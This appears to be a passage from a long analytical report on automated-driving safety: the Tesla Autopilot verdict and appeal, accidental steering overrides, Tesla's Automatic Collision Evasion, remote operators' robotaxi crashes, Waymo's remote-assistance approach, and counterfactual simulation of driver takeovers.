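| Cap at one times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |

Bloom rejected Tesla's post-trial motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, supports Tesla in the appeal and relies on Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The Banner court cited evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards.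 If the Eleventh Circuit finds the two cases alike, it could remove the $200 million in punitive damages and still leave Tesla 33% at fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending on its case page, last updated July 9, 2026.

### What other courts can take from it

The jury did not have to say which defect it had found. Singleton Schreiber attributes the verdict to the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads and to poor driver monitoring. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* mentions that the technology let McGee look away and failed to warn him that the road was ending. Neither account reports that the jury decided a car must brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Tesla is using this uncertainty to argue that it should get a new trial if the evidence for any one theory was insufficient.

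It also mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car. McGee, the driver, would have had a much harder time suing over his own injuries. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

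Florida courts also judge a design by the technology available when the car was made. Tesla's claim that no car available in 2019 could have stopped will not help it with a car built in 2026 if better emergency braking has become common by then. FSD (Supervised) stops for stop signs, so its users have more reason than McGee had to expect the car to handle an intersection. But a driver who presses the accelerator to hurry the car through a stop sign knows which decision they are overriding.

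Juries may not get many chances to consider these differences. Tesla has settled several cases since the verdict, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death that involved FSD, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Legislators could also limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. A Florida bill to do so died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again next session, as Electrek notes.

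## Accidental steering overrides and Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

The drivers in Katy and Key Largo overrode the software with the accelerator. Drivers can also override it with the steering wheel, and they can easily do so by mistake because their hands often rest there. In FSD (Supervised), if the cabin camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car displays a message to apply "slight force" to the wheel as proof of attention. A driver who applies too much force switches the system off.

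### How a car detects a steering override

Carmakers detect a driver's override by measuring torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the center of the steering wheel. The wheel's angle does not show who is steering, because in nearly all cars a mechanical linkage joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and it turns the same way whether a person or a motor is doing the work. Electric power steering already has a torque sensor where the steering shaft enters the rack, the mechanism that turns the front wheels. The sensor's reading normally sets how much the motor helps the driver, but when software is steering, a reading above a threshold counts as an override.

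Tesla's manual gives no steering-torque threshold for overriding FSD (Supervised), but a rough calculation shows why choosing one is difficult. A forearm and hand weigh about 1.5 kg. Resting on the side of the steering wheel's rim, 18 cm from the center, they produce about 2.6 newton-meters of torque. A threshold of 2 newton-meters would let a resting arm switch the software off. A threshold of 5 newton-meters would prevent that, but the driver would have to push on the rim with about 28 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag, to take over. Most people can do that easily when they expect to, but it is harder with one hand in a sudden emergency.

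Engineers can also require the torque to last for a minimum time. A minimum of a fifth of a second would filter out many bumps in the road, but it would also delay deliberate overrides, and a car at 55 mph travels about 5 m in that time. It would not filter out a resting arm, which can press on the wheel for minutes.

A high threshold can also cause the driver to turn the wheel too far, because the steering motor works against the driver until the torque reaches the threshold and then suddenly stops while the driver is still pushing hard. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash* says that its writer's Model 3 once veered toward an emergency exit on a highway, and that he almost overcorrected into a vehicle in the next lane when he took over. InsideEVs covered a driver's claim of being unable to overpower FSD at all, but doubted it because force on the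 wheel is supposed to switch the system off.

US regulators criticized Tesla's older Autopilot for resisting the driver's steering and then switching its own steering off, which they said could discourage drivers from making small corrections (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The competing systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. With this design, an accidental nudge of the wheel interrupts lane centering only briefly.

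### When the steering stops but the cruise control does not

In Autopilot, a steering override turned off lane centering but left cruise control on. The car kept its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so a driver who had nudged the wheel by accident could easily think Autopilot was still steering.

NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the automated steering by accident or without realizing it. The agency studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 of those the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Some drivers had exceeded the torque threshold once, while others had changed the car's direction with a series of smaller inputs.

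A car can leave its lane quickly once nobody is steering. At 65 mph, a car pointed 2° away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about 1 meter per second. A typical car centered in a highway lane has about 0.9 meters of space on each side, so it would reach the line in under a second.

These 111 crashes made up about a quarter of the 467 that NHTSA considered relevant to its investigation. None was fatal, whereas there were 13 fatal crashes among the 211 in which a car on Autopilot hit something ahead of it. The count is also a poor measure of how often accidental overrides happen, because it leaves out cases in which the driver noticed in time to avoid a crash.

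Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy included changes to reduce mode confusion, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

An obvious solution is to switch off the speed control and the steering together. A complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), describes a possible side effect. The owner had just bought a 2026 Model Y after driving a 2021 model for four years. Turning the wheel had left cruise control on in the old car, but it switched off both cruise control and automatic steering in the new one. The owner wrote that they steered into another lane on a six-lane interstate to avoid a car that had swerved into theirs. Cruise control switched off, strong regenerative braking slowed the Tesla, and they had to press the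 accelerator hard to avoid being hit from behind.

Nobody has verified this account, and one complaint is not enough to tell how common the problem is. But the mechanism is plausible, because an electric car can slow considerably when neither the driver nor the software is applying power. At a deceleration of 0.2 g, it would lose about 13 mph in three seconds, and a car behind it at a steady speed would get about 9 m closer, which could be most of the gap after an emergency lane change.

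Neither arrangement suits every steering override. If the driver nudged the wheel by accident, slowing down is safer because a slower car does less damage when it leaves the road, but if the driver has just swerved into a gap in traffic, holding speed is safer. Tesla could reduce the risk of slowing down in traffic by cutting power gradually over a few seconds, with a distinct sound to alert the driver that the software is no longer steering.

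### The 2025 crash in Alabama

On February 26, 2025, a new Model 3 was taking its driver to work through Toney, Alabama, on FSD (Supervised) version 13.2.8. Carscoops (2025) reports that video from the car shows an uneventful drive along a straight two-lane road in good light. Just as an oncoming car passed, the Tesla turned hard left, crossed the other lane, hit a tree and rolled over. The impact came less than three seconds after the turn began. The driver, whom Electrek identifies only as Wally, needed seven stitches in his chin.

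Wally said that he was watching the road, that the wheel began "turning rapidly", and that he had no time to react. He asked Tesla for the car's data and later posted some of it online, in charts of steering torque, steering angle, speed and braking. Anonymous posters argued over the charts in the forum thread *Self driving cars are still decades away*. One poster read them as showing about 1.5 seconds between the start of the swerve and the first impact, with no deliberate braking in that time.

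Some posters thought Wally had ended the automation himself. They took the torque trace as evidence that someone had applied force to the wheel, perhaps with an arm resting on the left spoke. If so, that force switched off FSD (Supervised) and turned the car to the left, and Wally would have had full control without knowing it. The 111 Autopilot crashes show that drivers do sometimes switch off automated steering by accident.

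However, the swerve was unusually hard for that kind of accident. If the tree was about 6 m to the left of the car's path, the car needed an average sideways acceleration of about 0.54 g to reach it in 1.5 seconds, which is a sharp turn rather than a gradual drift out of the lane. With power steering, a steady pull of a few newton-meters might still be enough to produce a turn that sharp.

Other posters thought the software had steered off the road, and pointed to half a dozen reports of sudden swerves by the same FSD version. Electrek suggested that the software might have mistaken shadows on the road for an obstacle, but acknowledged that this was speculation. Carscoops noted that in other people's tests with objects on the road, FSD nearly always slowed or stopped, and very rarely steered hard at speed. Those results make a swerve around a nonexistent obstacle less likely, but they don't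 rule out a different software error.

Both could also have happened, with the software beginning the swerve and Wally grabbing the wheel a moment later. His torque would then have switched the system off, and the log would show a driver's override even though the software had caused the emergency.

### What the torque record can show

The posters disagreed about whether the sensor reacts when the motor turns the wheel and nobody is holding it. One was certain that it reads practically zero, while another expected it to register the motor's force.

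Basic mechanics suggests that neither is quite right. The steering wheel has inertia, so it lags slightly when the motor turns the shaft below it, and the sensor between them registers a torque. A typical steering wheel has a moment of inertia of roughly 0.04 kg m². If the motor swung it through 45° in a quarter of a second, speeding it up for half of that time and slowing it down for the rest, the torque would be about 2 newton-meters, which is about as much as a resting arm produces.

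The direction of the torque would differ, however. When a driver pulls the wheel left, the torque points left from the beginning, but when the motor starts a left turn, the wheel lags behind and the sensor first registers a torque to the right, as if someone were resisting. The order of events also matters, because in a turn that the driver started, the torque rises before the angle changes.

The data would have to be unfiltered and recorded at a high rate to show this. One poster worried that the charts might contain only one measurement per second, joined by smooth lines. At that rate, the whole swerve would fit between two or three points. Even at ten measurements per second, it would be hard to tell whether the driver started the turn or grabbed the wheel a tenth of a second after the software started it. The commands sent to the steering motor would answer the question much more directly,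 since they would show whether the software had commanded a left turn.

The lack of automatic emergency braking doesn't show who turned the wheel either. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of the owner's manual, lists sharp steering among the inputs that prevent or stop emergency braking. That might explain why the car didn't brake for the tree, whoever was steering.

A log can also show who ended the automation without showing why. After a Cybertruck hit a concrete barrier at a fork in a Houston highway in August 2025, Musk said the driver had disengaged FSD four seconds before the impact. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argues from the video that this account is too simple. The log entry is the same whether a driver takes over because the car is heading for a barrier or bumps the wheel on a clear road.

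### A system that switches itself on

In September 2026, Tesla introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which is designed to tell these cases apart while the car is moving. It can activate FSD (Supervised) while a person is driving. The feature arrived with FSD version 14.3.9 and requires an FSD license or subscription (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD 14.3.9*).

The feature has three triggers. The first is an imminent frontal collision that braking alone may not prevent. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), the feature also activates when the car detects that the driver is not paying enough attention, for instance because they are reaching toward the back seat, or that FSD "may have been unintentionally disengaged". In each case, the software tries to keep the car safe "and then continue driving", so the driver does not automatically get control back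 when the danger has passed.

According to Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*, Automatic Collision Evasion requires the car to be on a divided highway, moving at less than 85 mph, with working steering and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) adds that the car needs Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. It is unclear whether the road and speed conditions apply to all three triggers. If they do, the feature could not have helped on the two-lane road in Alabama.

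The driver's controls work differently during an evasion. The table compares Gear Live's description with the rules in Tesla's manual for ordinary FSD driving and for emergency braking.

| Driver's action | FSD (Supervised) | Automatic emergency braking | Automatic Collision Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Switches off | Stops if the driver presses and releases the pedal | Continues, with extra braking |
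| Presses the accelerator | Stays on | Stops if the press is hard | Continues; the pedal has no effect |
| Turns the wheel | Switches off | Stops if the turn is sharp | Stops only if the driver uses real force |

Letting the brake cancel the maneuver would be risky because startled drivers brake by reflex, and a driver who did so halfway through a swerve would suddenly have to finish it. But the brake switches FSD off at any other time, so drivers may press it and assume they are back in control. Tesla also goes further here than in the accelerator overrides described earlier, since the software can ignore the brake at highway speed.

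Drivers can turn off emergency braking for the current trip. When Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, it did not say whether drivers could turn that off too, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*.

### When swerving is better than braking

The case for letting the car steer is strongest at high speed. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, but the distance it travels forward while moving sideways grows only in proportion to speed. Moving sideways by a distance d at acceleration a takes a time of √(2d/a). At 0.8 g, the tire grip assumed for Katy, moving 2 m takes about 0.71 seconds.

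| Speed | Distance to move 2 m sideways | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 10 m | 11 m |
| 45 mph | 14 m | 26 m |
| 60 mph | 19 m | 46 m |
| 70 mph | 22 m | 62 m |

At 70 mph, a car between 22 m and 62 m from an obstacle can steer around it but cannot stop in time. Real cars need somewhat more room to steer around it, because the tires take time to build sideways force and the car has to straighten out afterwards. The next lane must also be empty.

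That range covers only about 1.3 seconds of driving, and many crashes develop more slowly. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal Autopilot crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel 156 m, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Prompt braking would have been enough in most of these cases if the software had recognized the hazard. Steering helps most when something appears suddenly, such as a car cutting in, or when the software detects a stationary object late.

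A mistake is also more dangerous when the car steers than when it brakes. A driver behind can often cope with a car that brakes unexpectedly, but a driver alongside has almost no time to avoid one that swerves. Tesla's driver assistance has a history of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no reason. Notebookcheck says a federal investigation into the problem closed in July 2026, after reports of it had fallen to a handful. Electrek, however, has documented FSD version 14 swerving toward a ditch for no apparent reason.

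### Was the disengagement an accident?

The trigger for accidental disengagement requires the software to infer what the driver intended. Most steering overrides are probably deliberate, so even an accurate detector could be wrong about most of the overrides it flags as accidental.

As a made-up example, suppose that one steering override in 200 is accidental, and that a detector catches 95% of the accidental overrides but also misclassifies 2% of the deliberate ones. Out of 10,000 overrides, it would react to about 48 of the 50 accidental ones and 199 of the 9,950 deliberate ones. About four out of five activations would go against what the driver wanted. To be right half the time, the detector could misclassify only about 0.5% of deliberate overrides. Tesla has not published the real rates.

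A driver who sees a ladder in the lane may jerk the wheel to avoid it. The torque is sudden, the car leaves its lane, and the driver may not have signaled. An accidental knock on the wheel could look much the same to the software. If the software has not recognized the ladder, it may take over and steer back toward the middle of the lane. The driver would then have to push hard against the wheel to finish the swerve.

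The software doesn't yet detect every reason to swerve. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3.9 list pothole avoidance as an upcoming improvement, so a driver who steers around a pothole is doing something FSD isn't yet designed to do. Electrek describes a different kind of deliberate override. Version 14 tried to take a highway exit too late, at over 100 km/h, and the driver grabbed the wheel to stay out of the ditch, which switched the system off. If the system had classified the override as accidental and switched itself back on, it might have tried the exit again.

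The cabin camera can help the software judge whether the driver meant to steer. A driver who is looking at the road with both hands on the wheel probably did, while one who is turned toward the back seat probably did not. The driver's next movements also help, because someone avoiding an obstacle keeps steering and then straightens out. But a car pointing 2° off course at 65 mph leaves its lane in less than a second, so the software has little time to wait for them.

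Tesla could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by making the first response milder. A loud warning would alert an inattentive driver while barely disturbing an attentive one. Gentle lane centering that yields to light steering input would correct a drift without stopping a deliberate swerve. The software could take full control only when the driver is clearly not looking or does not respond.

Version 14.3.9 also lets drivers select a reason on the screen after they take over. Their answers could help Tesla estimate how many overrides are accidental, although drivers who have just been frightened may not answer carefully. It would be more informative to know how often drivers forcefully cancel an evasion the software has started.

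Gear Live stresses that the driver remains responsible at all times, including while the car is steering itself to avoid a crash. That is harder to defend here than in ordinary FSD driving, where the driver agrees to supervise the system by pressing the button to start it. A driver who has deliberately switched FSD off has not agreed to supervise it, and may need a moment to realize that it is on again.

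## Remote operators who drove robotaxis over curbs and grass

A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, so the person who takes over from its software can be in an office miles away. In remote driving, this operator controls the car's steering and speed directly. In remote assistance, the operator gives the software advice, such as which path to take around a parked truck, and the software can accept or reject it.

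Tesla, which launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, uses both. It described its rules in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey dated March 26, 2026. Operators step in only when the software or a rider requests help, and they can send advice or simple commands, such as a short nudge forward or backward. They drive the car only as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is a takeover, although the car still enforces limits on speed and acceleration. Tesla did not explain how control returns to the software.

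### Three crashes below 10 mph

Tesla must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. It kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential for about a year, then released the first 17 in May 2026. A remote operator was driving in two of those crashes, and Tesla reported a third such crash soon afterwards.

In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of an Austin street and would not move forward. Tesla did not explain why. The safety monitor, who rides in the car to supervise the software, asked for help. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the remote operator took over, "gradually increased vehicle speed", and turned toward the left side of the street. The car then went up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries but did not go to the hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. Engadget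 reported that there were no passengers.

The second crash, also in Austin, happened in January 2026. The monitor, again the only person aboard, asked for help with navigation, and the car was stationary when the operator took control. The operator drove straight ahead at about 9 mph into a temporary barricade at a construction site, scraping the left front fender and tire. NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), which contains Tesla's description, does not explain why the software had stopped. The construction work may have been the cause, but this is a guess.

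Before the Houston crash of May 2026, the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. With a remote operator's support, it went onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator kept trying to recover it. There was no passenger, and NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) mentions no safety monitor. The report lists the driver as "Remote", which Tesla had not done in any earlier report, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

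The low speeds probably explain why nobody was badly hurt. A car going 9 mph has 9% of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph. Responsibility is simpler to assign than in Benavides, because Tesla employs its remote operators, and employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. A bystander hurt by a remotely driven Tesla could therefore bring a claim against the company whether the software or the operator had made the mistake.

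### Five crashes out of an unknown number of takeovers

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported that two more filings had brought the total to five by October 2026. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over, and Tesla did not say why the fifth car needed an operator. The article also reports that Tesla filed all five with its automated driving system marked as engaged, and that two did not list a remote operator in the field for the driver, so a search of that field alone would have missed them.

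Lambert also points out, correctly, that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But the data consists of crash reports, which exclude takeovers where the operator freed the car without hitting anything, so it can't be used to judge how dangerous remote driving is. Five crashes would be one in 20 takeovers if Tesla's operators had taken over 100 times, but one in 2,000 if they had taken over 10,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

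Comparing crashes per mile is a little more informative. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, so the five with a remote operator driving make up about 12%. Operators would have to drive about 12% of the miles for remote driving to be no more crash-prone per mile than the rest of the service. That is hard to believe, because remote driving is a last resort and is limited to 10 mph. Many of the other crashes were not caused by the Tesla. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists the first 17 crashes, and in eight of them another road user ran into the Tesla. The software was driving in seven of the other nine, and a remote operator in two.

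Collisions per mile are not a fair measure of a remote operator's skill, because operators drive only a few meters at a time, in places the software couldn't handle. A human sitting in the car might scrape a fender there fairly often too.

### Why remote driving is hard

Electrek says remote operators must cope with delay, a limited view and no physical feel for the car. The crashes suggest that delay may matter least at these speeds.

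Delay affects remote driving in both directions, because the operator sees the road as it was a moment ago and the operator's command then takes time to reach the car. Tesla's letter to Markey omits his question about delay. Waymo, answering the same inquiry, put its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centers, or about 0.3 seconds for a round trip. The table assumes that round-trip delay, a one-second operator reaction time, and the same dry pavement assumed for Katy.

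| Speed | Distance covered during the 0.3-second delay | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 7.1 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 29 m |

At 10 mph, a connection delay of 0.3 seconds adds 1.3 m to a stopping distance of 5.8 m. That could matter next to a barricade, but it doesn't explain a drive across a street and into a fence. If the car in the July crash covered about 10 m from a standstill and gained speed steadily to 8 mph, the drive lasted between five and six seconds. An operator with a good picture and the same 0.3-second delay would have had time to stop. Either the picture was poor, the connection was much slower than Waymo's, or the operator made a mistake that a driver in the car could also have made. Tesla's description doesn't show which, though the company says its system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

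Delay also affects steering. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no response for a third of a second may turn it further, and then has to undo the excess after another delay. This makes the car weave, and the problem gets worse with speed, which is a good reason for a low speed limit.

The view was probably the problem in Houston. A stump in long grass is hard to see from anywhere, but a driver in the car can lean over, open the door or get out and look, while a remote operator has only the cameras. At a curb, physical feedback matters more than the view. When a front wheel hits the curb, a driver in the car feels a jolt and usually brakes, but a remote operator has to notice the picture tilt. At 8 mph, the car would travel 4.6 m past the point of impact during one second of reaction time plus the connection delay, and the fence may have been closer than that.

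Remote driving also tends to begin in difficult situations, because the operator takes over when the software is already stuck. The scene may be rare in the software's training data, such as a half-closed street or a dead end with no room to turn, and the operator has less information about it than a driver in the car would have. In the accelerator overrides in Katy and Key Largo, by contrast, the software was driving normally on ordinary roads, and the driver's input made the situation harder.

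### Handing back a car that is on the grass

If the operator in Houston had missed the stump and returned control to the software while the car was still on the slope, the software would first have had to find the road. A policy trained on ordinary driving learns from views within the lane, where lane lines are visible and the curb is at the edge of the image. From the grass, the curb is between the car and the road, there may be no lane lines in view, and the nearest smooth surface might be a driveway or a footpath. A map and satellite positioning help, but a 2 m error can make a car beside the lane appear to be in it.

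The driving software then has to choose a path that it should normally reject. If it treats everything off the road as forbidden, every route back breaks that rule, and the car may stay where it is. If training teaches the policy to cross a few meters of sidewalk to return to the road, it must not also teach the policy to use the sidewalk to get around a delivery van. Some researchers have started learned policies off the road to test whether the policies can return.

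A typical US curb is about 15 cm high, close to the ground clearance of many cars. Driving down one at an angle or too fast can damage a tire or scrape the underside, so it is often better to drive farther along the grass to the nearest driveway. The car also has much less grip on wet grass than on pavement.

Pedestrians make the last part slow. A car 4.8 m long crossing a 1.5 m wide sidewalk at 2 mph blocks it for about seven seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 10 m in that time, so the software has to check at least that far in both directions, including behind the car, and farther for a child on a scooter. The car has to let these people pass, then yield to traffic as it enters the road. Delivery robots yield to people on sidewalks all day, but a robotaxi's training data will contain few examples of this beyond driveways and parking lot exits.

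The simplest solution is to prohibit handback there. The operator could drive the car back into a lane and stop, and the software could resume control only after confirming the car's position. GM similarly tells Super Cruise drivers to center the car before the system resumes steering. The drawback is that the operator has to drive farther over the kind of ground where the Houston operator hit the stump.

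### Advice that the software can reject

By contrast, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, told Markey in a letter dated February 17, 2026, that the company has never used remote driving. According to the letter, the software sends a request to an agent when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could proceed confidently by itself. The agent replies with information or a suggested path, on average within seconds. The software keeps driving in the meantime and resolves most requests before the agent answers. It checks any suggested path against current sensor data. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

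Remote advice needs few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Safety also depends much less on the connection, because if an answer is late, the car waits or drives without it.

The one exception is for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of the letter, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. It resembles the Houston case mostly in speed, though Electrek considers it "almost exactly the Houston scenario". Waymo designed the tool to move a car out of fast traffic and onto a shoulder, while Tesla's operator was steering freely out of a quiet dead end and over grass.

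Most of the industry shares Waymo's position. Of the seven companies Markey asked, only Tesla said that its remote operators may drive the car themselves. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, ruled out remote driving for Aurora's driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave similar answers. In more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

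Waymo's design would probably have prevented the first of the three Tesla crashes, since a fence is easy to detect and the path to it led over a curb. It is less certain that the design would have prevented the crash into the barricade, because software that has trouble with a construction site may also misjudge what it can drive past. The stump was hidden, so checking the path might not have revealed it, but the software would probably have refused to drive onto the slope. The car would then have stayed in the dead end until someone came to collect it.

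### When the advice is wrong

The software's ability to reject an agent's advice protects against only some mistakes. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the software can detect the cyclist and wait. But if an agent wrongly reports that a closed street is open, the sensors may detect no obstacle. The software requested help because it could not tell whether the street was closed, so it is poorly equipped to detect the error. A wrong answer about a traffic signal or a police officer's gesture would be even harder to catch, since the danger may come from other drivers who expect the car to obey.

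Waymo's letter contains no evidence on how often this happens. Markey had asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined to answer in public, saying the details were trade secrets. It also withheld the number of requests. Motional said it had had no crash or near miss that its remote staff caused or contributed to. The comparison of 2,700 reports doesn't show the frequency either, because it concerns operators who were driving, and a crash that followed bad advice would count as one in which the software was driving.

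Waymo's account has some outside support. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the program in 2025 and spent several days at one of the centers. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that its agents assist but do not drive. This is good evidence about the agents' role, but not about how often they are right. Senator Markey's office (2026) described the companies' answers as a "stunning lack of transparency".

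### What remote driving is for

Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can move a car stuck in a dangerous position sooner than a field worker or first responder could. A car that has stopped on a railroad crossing or in front of a fire station should not wait twenty minutes for a person to arrive. If its software rejects every path the operator suggests, having the operator drive it away slowly and carefully is much safer than leaving it there.

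None of the three crash descriptions mentions such a danger. One car was at the side of a street and another was in a dead end, where waiting for help would mainly have caused a delay. Tesla could reserve remote driving for cars that are in danger or blocking others, and send someone to the rest. That would be expensive with a large fleet, and a stranded car is a nuisance even when it endangers nobody.

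Tesla could also let the software brake for obstacles while the operator steers. This would probably have stopped the car before it reached the fence. It is unclear whether the car's emergency braking was active in these crashes, but if it was, it did not prevent them. Letting the software brake would also sometimes bring back the original problem, because the car may stop for an obstacle that isn't there, and the operator then needs to be able to drive on. A reasonable compromise would be to let the operator cancel the braking after coming to a full stop and checking the cameras again.

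The choice matters more in cars that nobody can easily drive by hand. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), they have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger or police officer can't simply get in and drive one off a sidewalk.

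## Manual takeovers to avoid an obstacle

At 7:16 a.m. on October 19, 2018, a Waymo test minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car in the lane to its left began moving over to get around a box truck blocking two lanes. The minivan's test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist riding at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and collided with the minivan's right rear corner. The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to the hospital. These details come from Waymo's filing with the state, the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018).

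The test driver had full control when the crash happened. The motorcycle had been directly behind the minivan a moment earlier and was gaining on it by about 3 m per second, so a driver who checked the right lane two seconds before steering could have found the lane empty.

Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that "our technology would have avoided the collision". In a simulation, the software slowed the minivan and moved it slightly to one side within its lane. Waymo also said that the software had correctly predicted what the car and the motorcyclist would do. The company could check those predictions against its records, but it had to simulate what the minivan would have done next. The post gives no speeds, distances or assumptions for that simulation.

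### Simulating the drive without the takeover

A counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different, in this case if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), published two years after the crash, describes how Waymo runs one.

Engineers start the simulation with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. They feed the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running and calculate where it would have driven over the next few seconds. Then they compare this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the simulated car never occupies the same space as another road user at the same moment, they count no contact.

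An overlap in the simulation doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because the other road users were responding to the human driver's actions. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the software slows the car, and the recorded car behind drives through it. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a certain reaction time, and checks again for contact. If the vehicles still collide, engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of impact.

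The assumed reaction time can determine the result. Suppose two cars are traveling at 45 mph, 1.2 seconds apart, and both can brake at 6 meters per second squared. If the front car brakes to a stop and the driver behind reacts in one second, the second car stops about 4 meters short. If the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, the second car hits the first at about 19 mph. Real drivers' reaction times vary by more than half a second, but the model used for the published results gives one fixed response to each situation.

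The method is also biased toward a lower crash count. Waymo models other people's reactions only when the first comparison finds an overlap, so this step can only remove crashes from the count. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated misses might have been collisions in reality if another driver had been distracted, and that some simulated collisions might not have happened.

In Mountain View, the driver of the car on the left may have kept moving over because the minivan was leaving the lane. If the minivan had stayed in its lane, that driver might have braked, or might not have noticed it. The recording can't show how the motorcyclist would have continued without the collision, so a simulation has to assume a path. Waymo's claim is still plausible, because the minivan could have stopped from 21 mph in about 6 m on dry pavement once the brakes were on, and staying in its lane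 would have left the motorcyclist room to pass.

In some simulations, other people cannot react. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for example, the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. This makes tests easy to repeat, but it can produce crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

### What operators prevented in Phoenix

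Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. In 27 cases where an operator took over, the simulation predicted contact if the software had kept driving. In two other cases, the car had a real collision after the takeover, but the simulated collision without the takeover was moderately worse.

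More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since the 27 that did were less than 0.1% of the total, operators must have taken over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. Most of these takeovers had nothing to do with safety, because Waymo counted every time the software was switched off.

Four of the 27 cases are almost the reverse of the Mountain View crash. Each time, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on, and another car tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, whereas in the simulation the software turned into the passing car. After the 2018 crash, Waymo had argued that constant all-round vision lets its software avoid this kind of collision, but these cases show that it did not always do so in 2019. The other drivers were, however, taking a risk by passing on the right.

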